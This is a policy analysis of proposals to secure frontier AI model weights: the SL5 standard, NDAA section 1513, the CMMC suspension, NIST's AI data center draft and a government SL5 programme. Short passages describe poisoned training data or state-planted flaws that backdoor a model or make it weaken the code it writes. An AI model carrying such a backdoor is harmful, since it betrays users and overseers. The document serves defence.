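The physical rules of ICD 705 carry over with few changes. A Red Zone needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing and alarms, and it can't have windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorized person inside. Phones and other wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are not allowed inside. When an alarm sounds, guards must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open and within 15 if it is in approved containers. Weights on a running cluster are closer to material in the open, although the standard does not state this explicitly.

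The government's role is much harder to replace. The SL5 standard replaces classified information with its own category, "SL5-protected information", and security clearances with private vetting. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies the room instead of a government accreditor, though the Task Force itself doubts whether that gives meaningful assurance.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the reasons for avoiding clearances. She considered the clearance process too slow for the AI industry, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing information into small compartments, as government programs do, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

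The private system has five Sensitivity Levels, or SenLs. The company assigns one to every position, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Luis Cosio, who also helped write the standard, explained on the forum Hacker News that the labels also apply to assets such as weights, training data and test sets, and determine who may use those assets and where.

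Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire that applicants for government clearances complete. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may legally use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Staff obligations also increase with the level. Staff at the two lowest levels sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves.

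This system is weak because a company cannot search government files. A foreign intelligence service that placed an agent at a developer would give the agent a clean history, and the evidence against the agent might exist only in intelligence records. The Task Force concedes that private vetting is inherently limited against the kind of attacker the Task Force assumes, and that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. The Task Force has not settled how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

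Dual authorization partly makes up for this, because one agent could not operate on the weights alone. It does not help if the foreign service recruits two people, which seems feasible with 1,000 experts and several years. Clearances would make that harder but would not rule it out.

The rules on entry create a more practical problem. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and two authorized people must be present at all times. But the whole SL5 Network is inside Red Zones, including the part where researchers are supposed to experiment freely. Read literally, the standard would require a custodian of the weights to escort each ordinary researcher whenever they work there.

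A developer could avoid this by raising most of its researchers to SenL-5, but then the group trusted with the weights would no longer be small. Letting SenL-4 staff work unescorted in the Red Zones that contain no weight enclave would make more sense, but Version 0.1 does not allow it.

### Poisoned data

A classified network can limit what it takes in from outside, but an AI developer has to bring in enormous amounts of text, code and images from the public internet, where an attacker can plant material. Carefully chosen examples could give the finished model a hidden flaw or cause it to weaken the security code it writes.

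The overlay to AC-4, NIST's control on the flow of information, requires all outside data to be held in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen the data for attacks on AI models, and only data that passes may go further. The detectors set aside anything suspicious or ambiguous, and people review all of it or, if there is too much, a sample. The developer records which version of the detector screened which data so that it can rescan old data when detectors improve.

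The staging area is easy enough to build and inspect, but the detectors may not work. The Task Force calls robust detection an open research problem and considers the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It also has not found a way to test or certify how well a detector resists attempts to fool it. An assessor could therefore confirm that a developer screens its data without learning whether the screening would stop a state attacker.

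This limits how useful SL5 is for SecureAI, which mainly addresses tampering. The standard's signed code and two-person rule would make it harder to alter the weights directly, but not to corrupt the model through its training data.

### Training across several sites

A single site may not have enough electricity for a large training run, so developers have good reason to spread the run over several. The standard makes this very difficult because it prohibits weight enclaves at different facilities from connecting directly over a network, and it requires any transfer too large for the outbound cap to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard.

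In the usual method of training across sites, each site works on different data and calculates a correction for every weight in the model. The sites then combine their corrections and continue from the same updated weights. A full set of corrections is roughly as large as the model. For a one-terabyte model under a one-megabit cap, one exchange would take 93 days, and a training run needs many exchanges. Sites using newer methods exchange corrections much less often, but still more than once every three months. Couriers with drives could deliver a finished model to another site, but they could hardly carry corrections back and forth often enough to train one.

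Raising the cap would remove the main protection against theft, because corrections and stolen weights are similar in size and both look like long streams of numbers. A developer that adopted the standard as written would therefore have to train each protected model at one site. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed distributed training in the June 2026 update.

Links outside the enclaves are possible, but traffic at each connection between facilities must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. This requirement comes from NIST's SC-29, which calls for varied technologies so that one flaw does not defeat the whole system. The National Security Agency follows a similar "Rule of Two" for classified data on commercial equipment.

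Using two suppliers protects against a mistake in one supplier's product, but not against someone breaking an algorithm that both devices use. The overlay does not require the devices to use different algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on December 2, 2026, that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, which makes such a break less remote. If someone breaks the algorithm later, an attacker could decrypt traffic recorded today. The next version of the standard should at least specify algorithms that are expected to remain secure.

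Distance is another difficulty. The SL5 standard requires any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit or cables with alarms. The government's ICD 705 requires this only for unencrypted traffic, so the SL5 standard is stricter. A company can protect a cable this way between two buildings on one campus, but doing so between two states would be extremely expensive, and the Task Force has also not settled how to handle long-distance links.

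### How developers have responded

The standard's acknowledgments thank people from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that either company endorses it. Both companies appear to be far from SL5. According to Faisal, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in a risk report that August, Anthropic had said that nation-state attackers with previously unknown methods of attack were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer was secure enough against them.

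Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the closest a developer has come to testing these ideas. The company aimed to start "moonshot" research projects by April 2, 2026, and began two. As part of this work, it prototyped air-gapped workflows and tested how much they reduced productivity, which is directly relevant to whether researchers could work on something like the SL5 Network. The work did not cover physical controls, including the shielded buildings that a developer would have to start constructing years before it needed them.

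## What has Congress told the Pentagon to require of AI contractors?

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI and impose them on contractors, whereas SecureAI and the SL5 standard are voluntary. The order is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025.

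FedRAMP and CMMC apply to systems that handle government data, whereas Section 1513 applies to AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and lists model weights among the parts to protect. It could therefore cover a developer's training cluster that holds no government data. But Congress set no deadline for the requirements, and in July 2026 the Pentagon halted a large part of CMMC, the program that Congress wanted the requirements to extend.

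### Protection in proportion to the harm from theft

The Secretary of Defense must first develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the framework to cover, among other things, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

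The list also includes insider threats, but that clause mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce, which is odd because the people best placed to copy a frontier model's weights work for the developer. The Pentagon can still add contractors' staff, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security and the list only gives examples.

The framework must be risk-based, with protection proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. This avoids the main flaw in SecureAI's tiers, which base protection on how agencies use a model. Two equally capable models should get the same protection against theft even if agencies use them differently.

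Section 1513 does not specify a measure of the harm a thief could do, such as training computation or a list of dangerous abilities.

"To the maximum extent feasible", the framework must draw on existing documents such as the NIST Special Publication 800 series, and the Pentagon must implement it as an extension of its own programs, including CMMC. The 800 series includes SP 800-171, the basis of CMMC Level 2, and SP 800-53, which the SL5 Task Force adapted for its standard. The Pentagon could therefore adopt much of the SL5 standard while still using the sources Congress named.

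### The tier for the most capable systems

A clause on "extreme security risks" tells the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. The requirements on contractors must be strong enough to protect against those attackers, and the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

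Federal law defines a national security system as a government system that handles classified information or has a sensitive military or intelligence function, such as commanding forces or running a weapon. It may belong to an agency or one of its contractors. The category is broad, so the comparison doesn't imply a single level of protection.

| National security system used for comparison | Existing standard | Place of that standard in proposals for protecting weights |
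|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | IL5 | Builds on FedRAMP, whose High level is one item in RAND's SL4 benchmark |
| Secret | IL6 | The base to which the SL5 Task Force adds 43 controls |
| Top Secret compartmented | ICD 503 and ICD 705 | Part of RAND's SL5 benchmark |

The Pentagon could choose IL5 and argue that it had complied. A developer in the strictest tier might then have no hardware limit on how fast data can leave its weight store. However, the same clause requires protection suited to the attackers that the Pentagon's risk assessments and threat reports identify. If those reports describe foreign intelligence services targeting frontier models, the Pentagon would have difficulty defending IL5 as sufficient.

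The Pentagon will probably also get help writing the requirements for this tier. Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Developers would not have to follow the guidance, but the Pentagon could copy parts of it into its requirements.

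The Pentagon must, as far as feasible, design the extra requirements to apply to all its software, though it may add components specifically for highly capable AI. A two-person rule works well for software in general, but a cap on outbound data would have to be one of the AI-specific components.

### Putting the framework into contracts

The framework alone would not bind any company, so the Pentagon must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds its own rules to the government's main purchasing rulebook, "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework.

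Under Section 1513, the requirements must be narrowly tailored to the technology and to each contractor's role in developing, deploying, storing or hosting it. For instance, a cloud company that only hosts a finished model would need to guard the machines that hold the weights, but would not need to screen training data for poisoned examples.

The Pentagon must also weigh the harm from slowing AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risk, and openly compare competing requirements. Some measures would be expensive, such as the SL5 standard's restriction of each training run to a single site.

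Congress did not specify how much delay is too much, so the outcome depends on who makes that judgment. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favor speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days to revise purchasing procedures so the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

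The legal publication Lawfare is more optimistic about security. It says Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree on cybersecurity, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI "employed securely."

Neither of Hegseth's statements settles much about the security of model weights. "Alignment" normally refers to whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and a department can use a model securely while the developer's own copy is poorly guarded. The case for speed also partly supports protecting weights, because a rival that steals a model gets the benefit of it without having to develop it. Section 1513 allows the Pentagon to take this into account, since the costs and benefits include those to American "technological leadership".

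### Does a rented model count?

Section 1513 protects "covered" technology, which means an AI system "acquired by" the Defense Department or one of its parts, together with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The definition names five kinds of component:

- source code
- the trained system's numerical parameters, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
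- the data used in its development
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness

Suppose a military command uses GPT-5.5 through Microsoft's Azure Government cloud. The command pays for the model's answers and never receives its weights. Someone reading the law narrowly could argue that the command has acquired a service, not an AI system.

Other sections of the act give this argument some support. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes section 1532 as a ban on "using or acquiring" AI from China and three other countries. Section 1512 refers to models "used in national defense applications". Congress could have chosen similarly broad words for section 1513 but wrote only "acquired".

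The broader reading, which includes rented models, still seems stronger. In federal purchasing rules, "acquisition" covers both goods and services, whether bought or leased. Section 1513 lists hosting among contractors' tasks, and its cost clause mentions the risks of "using commercial software". Developers normally keep the weights of their best models and rent out access, so if rented models did not count, the tier for the most capable systems would apply to very few of them.

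If the definition covers GPT-5.5, it probably also covers the copy of the weights on OpenAI's training cluster, because it includes the acquired system's weights without distinguishing between copies. It also includes training data and development methods, which developers do not normally hand over with access to a model. Including them would have little effect if the framework applied only to the government's copy.

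The framework must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals the technology, and that risk is the same whichever copy the thief takes. This weakens an objection a developer's lawyer could raise, that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies" and that stealing the training copy hardly affects how the command uses GPT-5.5.

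### Who would have to protect the developer's copy?

The requirements may not apply to the developer, even if its copy is covered. They bind a "covered entity", a company with a contract or other agreement "with the Department of Defense" under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. In the Azure example, Microsoft has that agreement. OpenAI would be Microsoft's supplier, and the text does not make suppliers covered entities. The Pentagon would have to require Microsoft to protect the copy in its cloud, but the statute would not require anyone to protect the copy on OpenAI's training cluster.

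The Pentagon could close this gap with a rule that makes contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, another law firm's analysis, predicts that the requirements will extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do. The General Services Administration's AI clause makes contractors pass its requirements on only to suppliers that handle government data.

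A direct contract makes the developer a covered entity, and such contracts exist. Basumallik and colleagues mention a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. But a developer that sells access to a commercial model usually trained it before the sale, with its own money. It could argue that it only deploys and hosts the model under the contract, so the Pentagon should not regulate the training cluster. The Pentagon could answer that the developer still stores the weights on that cluster.

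| Arrangement | Is the model covered technology? | Must the developer protect the copy on its training cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon pays a developer to train a model | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon buys access from the developer | Probably | Probably, though the developer could dispute it |
| The Pentagon buys access from a cloud company | Probably | Only if the rule extends to suppliers or the developer has its own agreement |
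| The developer has not sold the model to the Pentagon | No | No |

The last row includes a developer's newest model before its first sale to the Pentagon and any model the developer keeps for its own research. An unsold model's weights are not covered, but the methods behind it may be if the developer also used them for a model the Pentagon has acquired.

In practice, protecting an old model could also protect a new one on the same cluster. But a developer could instead move the old weights to a separate, well-guarded store and leave the cluster's security unchanged. To prevent that, the Pentagon could apply the requirements to any facility where a contractor trains highly capable models. It would probably need other legal authority to do so, since the definition is tied to systems the Pentagon has acquired.

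### No public draft after almost a year

The Pentagon had to update the congressional defense committees on its progress by June 16, 2026. It does not appear to have published that update, a draft framework or a proposed purchasing rule by early December. It may still have met the June deadline, because the law requires only that it inform the committees.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for either the framework or the contract requirements, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes. The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, funding needs and measures of progress, but the Pentagon chooses the dates.

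CMMC is a discouraging precedent. It began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act, signed in December 2019, and the Pentagon finished the rules only in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, the AI requirements would enter contracts in late 2031, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for SL5. The AI framework could take less time because it can reuse existing standards, but it depends on a program that the Pentagon is now revising.

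Two neighboring sections have firmer dates but do less to protect weights on a training cluster. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a report on current practice was due by August 31, 2026. Section 1533 creates a team that must finish a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework will grade models by how the department uses them and take its security requirements from FedRAMP.

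Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress press for faster work through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. Industry and universities may also get a chance to influence the framework, because section 1513 directs the Pentagon to seek their collaboration.

### The halt to outside assessments

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which was due to begin on November 10. According to Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026), contractors no longer need an outside assessment for Level 2 or a government assessment for Level 3. The suspension lasts until the department restores or replaces those requirements.

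The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) mainly because of the burden on small companies. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

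Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) adds that the department will use a list of ten basic standards as a practical benchmark. The list may help a small machine shop, but basic precautions would not stop the attackers that section 1513's strictest tier is meant to address.

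There is good reason to doubt self-assessment. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. A contractor that misrepresents its security risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money, and Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements under the act in 2025. But a lawsuit comes after the fact and cannot recover stolen weights.

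The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the program. The task force's mandate includes replacing "costly third-party compliance models" with more scalable security measures, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the task force included leaders from the department's acquisition, intelligence and information offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies did not mention the Pentagon's chief AI office, which leads the section 1533 team, though she declined to name individual members.

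Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department received more than 1,100 responses to the review, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform.

The Cyber AB defended the program, which is unsurprising because its role is to accredit CMMC's outside assessors. It called CMMC's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork. The assessors asked how the department would prove that contractors follow the rules, a fair question that Davies acknowledged was unresolved.

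The task force's final report was due in mid-September. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. Since then, the Pentagon does not appear to have restored outside assessments or announced a full replacement.

### What the halt means for section 1513

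The Pentagon must still write an AI framework despite the halt. Section 1513 names CMMC as only one of the programs the framework should extend, and only as far as feasible. The Pentagon could build on its cloud impact levels or its rules for national security systems instead.

It would have had to do so anyway for the strictest tier. RAND lists even CMMC's highest level only at SL3, one level below what it considers necessary against foreign intelligence services, so restoring Phase 2 in full would not be enough for that tier.

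The more serious loss is the system for checking compliance. CMMC was supposed to give the Pentagon a network of outside assessors and a procedure for government inspections, which an AI framework could have used. If the reformed program relies mainly on self-assessment and the framework extends it, a developer could be assessing its own defenses against a foreign state.

The Pentagon's reasons for the halt do not justify that result. Outside assessments are a heavy burden for a machine shop with 20 employees, but a company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford an assessor. The strictest tier would apply to only a handful of such companies. The Pentagon could exempt small contractors and still require outside assessments in that tier.

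Part of Davies's criticism supports the kind of protection that weights need. She complained that CMMC is all about data and does nothing to make a manufacturing line more resilient. A training cluster is like a manufacturing line because it may hold no government data and still produce something the military depends on. If the reformed program protects the places where contractors make their products, the Pentagon could extend it to training clusters more naturally than the old one.

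Davies also wants to replace occasional checks with continuous ones, arguing that "Compliance doesn't equal security." Continuous checks suit AI developers because their software and staff change constantly. Section 1513 already requires the framework to cover continuous monitoring and to evaluate commercial tools for it. Monitoring could detect an unusual flow of data out of a weight store, but someone would still have to visit the building to test its walls and alarms.

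### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could strengthen section 1513 in its next defense act, but the bill has moved slowly. Senate Democrats blocked it on July 14, 2026 over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version later that month, 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House version with a Senate version that had still cleared only committee.

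The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early House text, included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting provisions as applying within the Pentagon, so a developer might not have to report a theft from its training cluster. They also point to provisions on using AI agents at scale and on competition among AI suppliers. None of the measures they highlight sets a deadline for the section 1513 framework. A separate Senate bill from October on Pentagon oversight of frontier models has not become law.

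Congress could still make a late addition to the defense act. Last year, the leaders of the two armed services committees released their final agreement on December 8, and the president signed it ten days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

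## What are the proposed high-security AI data centers, and whom would they protect?

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write rules for AI contractors but leaves the contractors to find suitable buildings. Other proposals address the buildings themselves. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, goes further and proposes that the government build sites that meet SL5.

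A high-security AI data center could protect an agency's data or a developer's model weights. An agency could use one to run models on secret data, and would mainly want to stop the data from leaking. The model might be an ordinary commercial one, or even one whose weights are public. A developer could use one to train and store its most valuable models, and would mainly want to protect the weights. In that case, the building might hold no government data. The Action Plan's data centers are for agencies, but most of the worry about stolen weights concerns developers.

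### What the White House asked for

The Action Plan discusses these data centers under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". It says AI is well suited to processing raw intelligence, so agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers that run the models must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That standard is close to RAND's description of SL5 and higher than RAND thought anyone could achieve in 2024.

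The plan recommends creating technical standards for high-security AI data centers and getting more agencies to use classified computing for AI. Despite the heading, neither recommendation is to build anything. The plan names the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead the work on standards. Industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers would help.

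The passage gives no deadline or budget, and it names four leaders without putting any in charge. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that the plan recommends actions but does not order them. The White House science office oversees the plan as a whole, according to a January 2026 hearing paper from the House Science Committee.

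Another part of the plan, more relevant to developers, recommends that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading AI companies protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. In a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2025), Janet Egan welcomed this because private companies lack the intelligence they need to respond to sophisticated states. She wanted the help to extend to data center owners and operators, and thought mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary. The plan does not connect this help to the new data center standards, so a developer could receive warnings about foreign hackers without having any standard to meet.

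### NIST's first draft

NIST published a first document, the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on July 27, 2026, a year after the plan. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a threat analysis and an overlay. It also describes the main threats to an AI data center and makes some basic recommendations. It has no list of testable requirements, so an assessor could not certify a building against it. NIST plans to write security guidelines later, using this analysis and its earlier work on supercomputers.

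The draft divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone does much more than it would in a scientific supercomputer. It takes in prompts from outside users, imports data from other systems and sometimes shares models with outside parties, which gives attackers more ways in.

Guo and Tomlinson list model theft, including theft by insiders, among the threats. They recommend keeping records of who uses each model, requiring human approval for critical actions, and using confidential computing, which can use encryption to hide data even from the data center's operator. Confidential computing is important when several companies share a building. The model's owner wants to protect its weights, the customers want to protect their data, and the operator wants to protect its machines from both. A developer whose model runs in a government data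 center is in a similar position because someone else controls the machines that hold the weights.

The draft is much less specific than the SL5 standard on some of the hardest questions. It mentions in one sentence that high-security data centers can limit how fast data enters and leaves, while the SL5 standard makes a hardware cap on outbound data central to its design. The draft also warns that training a model across several sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, but its recommendations do not address such training separately, whereas the SL5 standard comes close to ruling it out.

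The draft also covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the site perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. A foreign intelligence service could attack through any of these, so the draft alone could not provide the protection the Action Plan calls for.

By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. Most of the military and intelligence data centers in the Action Plan would presumably hold such systems, so the finished guidelines would not automatically apply to them. Private companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and NIST's work may therefore be more useful to developers than the plan's heading suggests.

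Voluntary guidelines can become requirements. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert, the law firm Wiley notes that SP 800-53 became one through FedRAMP and federal contracts, and says the new draft, SP 800-239, could too. The Pentagon would have a ready way to require it, since section 1513 directs the department to draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the draft.

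Several more detailed standards are in progress. The week before the draft came out, NIST and the Pentagon's supercomputing program held a two-day workshop, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes opening remarks by an official from the intelligence director's office and talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and AI705, a version of ICD 705 for AI data centers. Bennett Tomlinson, who co-wrote the draft, spoke about a CAISI framework for a data center security standard.

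The RAND standard could be useful sooner than the others, because more developers could reach SL3 without putting up new buildings. It would still fall well short of the security the Action Plan proposes for military and intelligence data centers.

The public comment period on NIST's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers lack established security standards, so the Action Plan's main request remained unmet a year after the White House made it. CAISI's acronym has meanwhile changed, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses CAISSI.

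FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI equipment needs something different. The SL5 standard takes a similar approach but starts from a higher baseline, since the SL5 Task Force plans to build on IL6. FAI also found that data center standards outside classified settings rarely do enough about stray electronic signals, so a developer that followed ordinary commercial standards would probably miss this threat.

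### Classified computing is expanding first

Companies have made more progress on the plan's other recommendation, classified computing for agencies. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Leidos, a large defense contractor, would run CoreWeave's AI cloud in accredited secure facilities for intelligence and defense customers.

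A month earlier, Amazon's cloud business had launched a Secret-level cloud for companies doing classified work. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, reported that Amazon was also offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. This is the clearest dollar figure connected with the plan's goals, and it comes from a supplier that wants the agencies' business.

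Both projects help agencies use AI on secret data. An accredited facility also protects any weights inside it, but the developer's training copy stays outside. In principle, a developer with classified contracts could use a Secret cloud to train a model for the government. Moving its commercial research there would be much harder, because many of its staff have no clearance.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government has not designated the data center industry as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers, coordinating with their owners and leading the response to an attack. NIST can write a standard, but it would not respond to a foreign state's attack on a developer's data center.

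### Federal land with security conditions

The government briefly planned to lease federal land to developers for data centers that could train the most advanced AI models. President Biden ordered this on January 14, 2025, shortly before leaving office, in EO 14141, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to identify at least three sites each, if possible. Developers would pay for the data centers and could own them, and the goal was to have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

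In return, developers would accept security conditions from the application onward. Applicants would have to submit a plan for protecting the site, including rules on who could enter and what they could bring. The departments would consider security when choosing the winners, whose leases would require them to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards would protect the buildings, equipment and data, as well as model weights that the developer created, used or stored at the site.

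NIST and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would choose the standards in consultation with the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have to report their investors, limit the involvement of anyone the government considered a security risk, and let the institute test their models for national security risks.

The order separately required the Pentagon to issue regulations within a year to protect the computer hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include FedRAMP's standards for high-impact systems. The Energy Department was to impose essentially the same requirements at its own sites.

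This plan addresses the theft of weights better than a procurement rule does. The conditions were part of the land lease, so they would have applied to a developer's training cluster even if the government never bought the model. They might also have applied to copies kept elsewhere, because the lease covered weights "developed" at the site, and a copy in a commercial cloud would still fit that description. The order does not address such copies directly, and a developer would probably have argued that the terms applied only at the site.

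The plan also had weaknesses. A developer that disliked the conditions could build on private land. NIST had to choose from existing standards, none written for AI data centers. The departments could also leave out any term they judged inconsistent with national security or the public interest.

None of these conditions is in force. President Trump revoked EO 14141 on July 23, 2025, the day he released the Action Plan and about six months before the hardware regulations were due. His new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still makes federal land available and directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data center projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

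The new order has no conditions about model weights. It makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", but this phrase more naturally refers to the base's safety than to the security of a tenant's models. An agency could still write the old conditions into a lease, since the new order does not prohibit them.

*US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that the Army was offering land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for commercial data centers. The Army will consider only proposals that also include a power plant. The Energy Department is turning a former uranium plant in Kentucky into an AI data center and gas complex, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Putting a data center on a military base could make a break-in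 harder, but it would do little to stop a thief who gets in over the network or recruits an employee.

### A national sprint to SL5

The Institute for Progress proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), is the most detailed plan for sites that could protect developers' models. It is by Sella Nevo, who helped write the RAND report that defined Security Level 5 (SL5). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a government program lasting two to three years. The White House's security council and science office would coordinate the program across the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation.

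The aim is to have the tools ready so that the government or a company can protect a model quickly if it becomes important to national security. Nevo argues that this does not in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use the tools until they are needed. The SL5 Task Force has a similar aim, but its standard is meant for developers to follow, while Nevo's program is mainly a list of tasks for government.

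Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not do this alone. First, a developer bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Second, developers compete hard with one another, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals do not.

The program has five areas of work:

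- **Software.** The National Security Agency would develop better ways to audit the enormous codebases of AI companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on rewriting insecure code and on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would help chip and server makers adopt its own technology against tampering and stray signals, some of which it has been reluctant to share. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain, and the government might stockpile critical parts.
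- **Personnel.** Two security agencies would develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. This may require exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- **Facilities.** The government would study, test and then build extremely secure data centers.
- **Security operations.** Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, and intelligence agencies would warn developers about threats.

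Some of this would fill gaps in the SL5 standard, especially in vetting staff and checking suppliers, where the government can do more than a private company.

The facilities would be developed in three stages. CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would first study whether they could convert existing buildings and what a new one would need. Defense or Energy would then set up small pilot sites that could run models but not do their initial training. If the pilots succeeded, one of the two departments would lead construction of full-scale sites. The government would own these sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

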